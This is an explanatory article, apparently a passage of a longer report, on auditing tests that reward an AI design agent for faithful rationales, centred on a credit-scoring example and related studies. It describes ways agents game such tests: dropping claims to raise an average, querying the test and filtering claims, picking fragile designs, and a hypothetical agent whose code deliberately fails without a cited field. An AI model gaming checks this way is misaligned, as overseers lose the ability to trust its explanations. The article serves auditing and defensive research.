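| Claim | Alteration | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history is important | Remove the field | 0.04 |
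| Savings are important | Remove the field | 0.02 |
| Decision trees suit these data | Use another type of model | 0 |
| The trees should be shallow | Allow deeper trees | 0 |

The losses add up to 0.06, so the score is 0.06 ÷ 4 = 0.015.

This score does not show that the design is good. A poor credit model can get a high score if it would be even worse without the things the agent mentions. The score also does not show why the agent chose credit history, and it covers only what the agent mentions. If the field for marital status and sex adds 0.05 to accuracy and the agent doesn't mention it, the score stays at 0.015 because there is no claim to contradict.

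A zero loss does not always refute a claim either, because fields can carry overlapping information, as reasoning steps can. Lee and colleagues' software partly deals with this by removing several fields together when the agent names three or more, but the result then doesn't show which of them mattered.

Small datasets add noise. The credit task sets aside about 200 applicants for the final test, so a chance change in one applicant's classification moves accuracy by 0.005. The software ignores losses below a threshold, but on this task the threshold is less than a tenth of that amount, so one such change is enough for a claim to pass.

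### Scoring better by claiming less

The agent can raise its score by deleting claims, without changing the design. If it deletes the claim about shallow trees, the average becomes 0.06 ÷ 3 = 0.02. If it also deletes the claim about decision trees, the average becomes 0.03, twice the original score. It can then delete the claim about savings, which is true and useful, and score 0.04 with one claim left. Deleting any claim whose loss is below the current average raises the average, so the agent scores highest by stating only its strongest claim.

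Other tests of explanations have the same weakness. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), an explanation scores well if a language model can use it to predict correctly what an agent will do in new situations. The paper warns that an explanation of a few simple behaviours may face easier tests than one that describes a broader policy. It recommends reading the score alongside a measure of how informative the explanation is.

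One widely used test inserts a word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole question in its explanation. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) define a measure as gameable if a model can score well on it when there is no statistical connection between what the model mentions and what affects its answer. They prove that the word-insertion test is completely gameable, and that the correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it is not.

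The lender could adapt this idea by removing every field in the design in turn, whether or not the agent named it. Suppose the design has eight fields, and removing any of four costs 0.02 while removing any of the other four costs nothing:

| Fields the agent names | Average loss per claim | Correlation between naming and loss |
|---|---|---|
| One that matters | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| All four that matter | 0.02 | 1.00 |
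| All eight | 0.01 | 0 |

The agent that names one important field and the agent that names all four have the same average but different correlations. The correlation in the last row is strictly undefined, because an agent that names every field gives no variation to correlate, and researchers count it as zero.

The correlation takes more computation, since the lender has to retrain the model once for every field. Siegel and colleagues also found that the correlation depends heavily on how wordy the explanations are and on what share of the changes have any effect, so the lender should be careful when comparing correlations from tasks where those differ.

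### How far the score steers the search

An agent gains little by gaming a score that hardly affects its reward. Lee and colleagues measure this incentive with a pressure ratio:

ρ = average of λ · *s* ÷ standard deviation of *Q*

The ratio's numerator is how much the score typically adds to the reward, and its denominator is how much accuracy typically varies from one proposal to the next. Both come from the proposals in one run. If the weight is 0.1, the score is 0.015 and the spread in accuracy is 0.02, the ratio is 0.1 × 0.015 ÷ 0.02 = 0.075. Deleting both idle claims would add only 0.0015 to the reward, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences of 0.02. If this agent never shortens its list, we learn nothing about whether the test resists gaming. At a weight of 20, the ratio would be 15, and the same deletion would add 0.3.

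The weight applied to an agent can differ substantially from the weight in its specification. Lee and colleagues set the weight at 0.1, but their software reduced it for some tasks and cut it again when a design's accuracy was low. On the credit task, the weight averaged 0.03. They had not designed the second cut to weaken the score, and they learned how much it did only by measuring.

The ratio has faults, some of which Lee and colleagues point out. It can be large just because accuracy hardly varies. It uses an average, so it does not show whether the score mattered a lot in a few rounds or a little in all of them. It can also be large when the score adds the same amount to every proposal's reward, which leaves their order unchanged.

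They therefore also went back over the proposals in each run and checked whether the score changed which one came out on top:

| Weight on the score | Runs where the winner changes | Average accuracy given up | Most accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 5 of 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 6 of 18 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 10 of 18 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 14 of 18 | 0.034 | 0.209 |
| 20 | 13 of 18 | 0.036 | 0.192 |

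In the original set-up, the score only broke ties between equally accurate designs. At a weight of 5, it changed most decisions and once lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. These figures leave out the score's effect on which design the original software chose to report. The software treated designs of nearly equal accuracy (within 0.035 on the credit task) as tied and preferred the one with the higher score.

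### Four failures and their probes

Lee and colleagues list four ways in which a test of this kind can fail, and pair each with something an auditor can measure:

| Failure | What happens | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | The software can't test the claims, or no alteration costs accuracy | Count how often it falls back on a default score |
| Too weak to matter | The score barely affects the search | Calculate the pressure ratio |
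| Fewer claims | The agent drops claims that lower its average | Raise the weight and count the claims, then instruct the agent to make fewer |
| Querying the test first | The agent tries out claims and keeps those that pass | Compare agents with and without access to the test |

They ran these probes on six design tasks: credit scoring; predicting the return of breast cancer; sorting records from Madelon, an artificial dataset in which 480 of the 500 fields are noise; sorting product descriptions; identifying butterflies; and predicting electricity prices. One language model, Upstage's Solar Pro 3, generated every design. They repeated each condition with three random seeds, for 180 runs, and later added 90 more to try a different search method.

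After each run, they recalculated the score on records the search had not used and treated this held-out score as a measure of the rationale's fidelity.

The design accidentally included one condition twice under different names. The differences between the two copies show how much results vary when nothing changes, so any smaller effect could be noise. The number of claims differed by up to 11.4% and accuracy by up to 0.048. The held-out score in one copy was 0.61 to 2.71 times the score in the other.

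The main problem was that the signal was weak. In the original set-up, the pressure ratio ranged from 0.007 on product descriptions to 0.089 on Madelon, so the agent had almost no incentive to game the score. Missing signal was a smaller problem, since the software fell back on a default score in at most 9.3% of cases on any task.

### The task where the score seemed to backfire

On product descriptions, results were worse when the score was added to the reward. Accuracy was 0.675 with the score added and 0.794 without it, and the held-out score was 0.056 with it and 0.163 without. The confidence intervals don't overlap for either measure, and the gap in accuracy is 2.5 times the largest difference between the duplicate runs. Lee and colleagues call this their most direct evidence that rewarding a test can damage what the test is meant to protect.

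Their other results make that explanation doubtful. This task had the lowest pressure ratio of the six, so the reward for the score could hardly have steered the search. When they later varied the weight on the same task, agents that earned nothing for the score had a held-out score of 0.069, close to the 0.056 that was blamed on the reward. Agents with weights of 1, 5 and 20 did better, at 0.164, 0.149 and 0.138. If the reward caused the damage, a much larger reward should not have removed it. Chance is a plausible alternative, because each condition had three runs and the generator varies this much.

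On the credit task, by contrast, the agent did slightly better on both measures with the score in its reward, but the confidence intervals overlap.

### Why the agent kept its long lists

Lee and colleagues then raised the weight in steps from 0 to 20, which took the pressure ratio to 41.7 on Madelon and 63.7 on electricity prices. The number of claims per round showed no significant downward trend on any task, and on the credit task it stayed between 10.6 and 12.2. A different search method with about twice as many rounds gave the same result.

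When told how the average worked and instructed to state fewer claims without losing accuracy, the agent cut its lists of claims by 18% on the credit task, 27% on Madelon, 34% on electricity prices and 35% on butterflies. On the other two tasks, the instruction made almost no difference. Because the prompt gave the information and the instruction together, the comparison does not show whether an agent that knew only the scoring rule would have exploited it.

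Lee and colleagues describe the null result as "largely structural", and the structure of the experiment does explain most of it. After each round, the agent saw its accuracy and its score but not the number of claims it had made. It had at most 38 rounds in which to notice a pattern, even with the second search method. The search compared types of design, and the length of the rationale was not part of a design's type. When the software removed several fields together, deleting one claim could leave the score unchanged. The statistical tests could detect only large trends. The result therefore does not show that the score is hard to game.

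Training might find what the search missed, because it changes the language model itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two models with about eight billion parameters on a test that inserts words. For example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model is asked whether the motive is "to be helpful" or "to take credit." If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer, its explanation should mention the word, and otherwise it should not. The model earned 1 when its explanation did this and 0 when it didn't.

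The correlation between influence and mention for inserted words rose to 0.54 in one model and 0.40 in the other. The explanations also became systematically shorter, especially when they did not mention the inserted word, although the reward did not depend on length. Cheah and colleagues call this a risk-averse strategy, since a short explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant by accident. They found no sign that the models were copying out the question to be safe.

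This differs somewhat from the trick of deleting idle claims, because a model that did not mention an influential word lost its reward and so could not do well by always saying little. But it could leave out context that a reader would want, and Cheah and colleagues accept that this may make oversight harder. Some of the improvement may also be illusory. Before training, they labelled which words influenced each model, and they did not update those labels, so a model's score could rise because its answers had drifted towards the old labels.

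### When the agent can try the test first

For the last probe, Lee and colleagues gave some agents a tool that reported how much accuracy a design would lose without a given field. These agents could use it up to four times per round before submitting, and they used it 3.1 to 3.9 times on average. The comparison agents had the same set-up without this tool. If access leads an agent to filter its claims, it should make fewer claims and a larger share of them should pass:

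| Task | Claims per round | Share of tested claims that pass | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 12.4 → 11.7 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5 → 10.3 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Madelon | 25.6 → 14.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Butterflies | 15.5 → 14.3 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.093 → 0.090 |
| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.069 → 0.024 |
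| Electricity prices | 8.9 → 11.1 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.040 → 0.041 |

Each arrow runs from agents without the tool to agents with it. The first four tasks show the expected pattern, but most of the changes are tiny. Only the drop in claims on Madelon and the rise in the pass rate on credit scoring are larger than the differences between the duplicate runs.

The credit result looks like the most alarming of the six, although the scoring rules could have produced most of the fall in its held-out score. That score fell by half while more claims passed, so a lender that tracked only the pass rate would have recorded an improvement. For designs with ten fields or fewer, the software caps each loss at 0.02. All three winning credit designs from agents with the tool had eight fields, so their average could not exceed 0.02 however good the claims were. The winning designs from the other agents had 11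 to 17 fields, so the cap did not apply. Once the agents with the tool had chosen small designs, at least 0.014 of the 0.018 fall was unavoidable.

Lee and colleagues disclose this rule and say it may explain part of the decline. The rule also affected two of the three winning Madelon designs. It did not affect product descriptions, but those results varied so much between runs that the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment therefore shows some filtering of claims but does not establish whether the filtered claims were less faithful.

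*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that someone with access to a test can defeat it. In the test, a program classifies film reviews and highlights words as its explanation. A second network, the evaluator, is used to predict the correct label from the highlighted words alone. The test's designers meant it to catch highlights that merely encode the program's answer. Hsia and colleagues got past it by running the evaluator on individual words and highlighting one that produced the answer they wanted, even though that word had no connection to how the program had classified the review.

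They then passed the test without access to the evaluator, by training four imitations of it and highlighting words that most of the imitations favoured. This worked with highlights of 50 words or more. A lender that withholds its testing tool can therefore still be deceived this way. An agent that has the credit data and can run code could remove the fields and retrain the models itself.

A test offers even less protection when the agent supplies both the prediction and the result. *VOUCH for Mathematical Reasoning* criticises a method in which a model predicts how its answer to a problem would change if someone altered a number, and passes if its later answer matches. A model that is consistently wrong passes as easily as one that is right. When the researchers used prompts designed to mislead the models, accuracy fell by up to 28 percentage points while the pass rate rose by up to 11.6.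 They reduced the problem by also requiring each model to predict what a second model would answer.

Lee and colleagues' test avoids this fault because the agent can't decide how accurate a retrained model will be. But the agent can choose designs that make its claims true. Suppose savings and current-account balance carry much the same information, so removing either one doesn't reduce accuracy and both claims score zero. If the agent drops savings from the design, accuracy might fall by 0.01, but removing the balance might then lower it by a further 0.03. At a weight of 1, the agent gains 0.03 from the score and loses 0.01 in accuracy, so it prefers the more fragile design. At a weight of 0.1, it would gain only 0.003 from the score, so it would keep both fields.

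### Better scores from the same explanations

Lee and colleagues' score belongs to a family of measures that remove what an explanation mentions and look for a change. Hsia and colleagues had already shown that one of these measures can rise dramatically while a program's predictions and explanations stay the same. The measure, called comprehensiveness, is

*f*(whole text) − *f*(text without the highlighted words)

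where *f* is the program's confidence in its answer. If a program is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, it scores 0.3.

Hsia and colleagues added a component that detected when the highlighted words had been removed from a review and then set the program's confidence in its original answer to zero. It did not affect ordinary reviews. With one method of highlighting film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even words highlighted at random scored 0.65 with the component, while the best of the real methods had scored 0.38 without it.

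This trick would not work directly with the credit agent, because Lee and colleagues' software trains a new model after each removal and the agent only chooses among standard model types. But many agents now write their own code. Such an agent could submit a training program that checks whether the credit-history field is present and deliberately performs badly if it isn't, and its claim about credit history would pass the test. To prevent this, the lender would have to control or inspect the training code. Another problem with retraining, as Hsia and colleagues point out, is that the retrained model is no longer the one someone wanted to explain.

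They take their results as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. They conclude only that current measures of explanations are unsuitable as targets, and leave open whether another measure could remain useful when optimised.

### Training on the right explanation

Researchers have also tried making good explanations part of training in the hope that good reasons will follow. In explanation-guided learning, a person marks the evidence that a model ought to use, and training minimises

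prediction error + λ · explanation error

The second term measures how far the model's explanation departs from the marked evidence. It resembles a rationale-scored reward, but it rewards agreement with a human's reasons rather than claims that hold up when tested.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) examined whether this changes what a model relies on. They trained models to name garments pictured on photographic backgrounds, and planted a misleading cue, such as a coloured patch in the corner, that usually matched the right answer. A model that relied on the patch would fail when the patch was randomised.

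The researchers compared two ways of using an outline of the garment. The first changed the explanation by penalising the model when a calculation of which pixels mattered pointed outside the garment. This increased the garment's share of the measured importance by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Changing the evidence, by also training the model on pictures that showed only the garment, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and more reliably made the model depend on the garment. These figures are somewhat favourable to both methods because the researchers picked the weight λ that gave the highest accuracy in each case.

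For the lender, this favours removing the personal-status field from the data over penalising explanations that cite it. However, when the misleading cue in the experiment was a colour tint over the whole picture, blanking out the background did not remove it, and the gains were weaker. Permitted fields that together reveal an applicant's sex would pose the same problem.

Neither method reliably made explanations more faithful, as measured by a test that removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest. In one case with a strong patch cue, combining methods raised accuracy, reduced reliance on the patch and produced explanations that focused on the garment, yet the explanations did worse on the removal test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the explanation towards the garment more than it had shifted the model. Before that training, the explanation had been faithful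 in that it pointed to the patch the model was using. The experiments used small image classifiers and artificial cues, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

Training on one measure of faithfulness does not reliably improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to do well on one measure at a time and then scored them on others in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Four of the measures altered the reasoning text, for instance by inserting a mistake or cutting it short. Training on one of these four improved another in only 96 of 144 comparisons.

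Another measure checks whether the model's answer changes after it unlearns the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Training on this measure carried over more reliably, improving scores on the text-based measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so the rates may differ for larger ones. These results are a reason for auditors to hold back at least one measure that the agent has never been rewarded for.

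### A procedure for auditing a test

Lee and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on such a test report the pressure ratio, count claims separately from scores, find out whether the agent could make fewer claims, and measure fidelity on data the test has not used. With the problems in their own experiment and the related work taken into account, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the complete scoring rule before any runs, including thresholds, caps and default values. List every place where the system uses the score, such as a rule for breaking ties.
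2. Run one condition twice without changing anything. Treat later differences of that size as noise.
3. Record the weight the agent actually faces, the pressure ratio, and how often the score changes which design wins. If it rarely does, raise the weight before drawing any conclusion about gaming.
4. Count the claims made, the claims tested and the claims passed, and report how often the test gives no result. Test some things the agent did not mention as well.
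5. Tell the agent how the score works and instruct it to game it. In separate runs, give it only the scoring rule, so that the effect of knowing the rule is visible.
6. Compare agents that can query the test with agents that can't, and check whether the second group could build a copy. Apply the same caps and removal rules to both groups' designs.
7. Score the winning designs on fresh data, with the original test and with a measure that played no part in the reward. If the rewarded score rises and the other does not, read the rationales before paying for any more of them.
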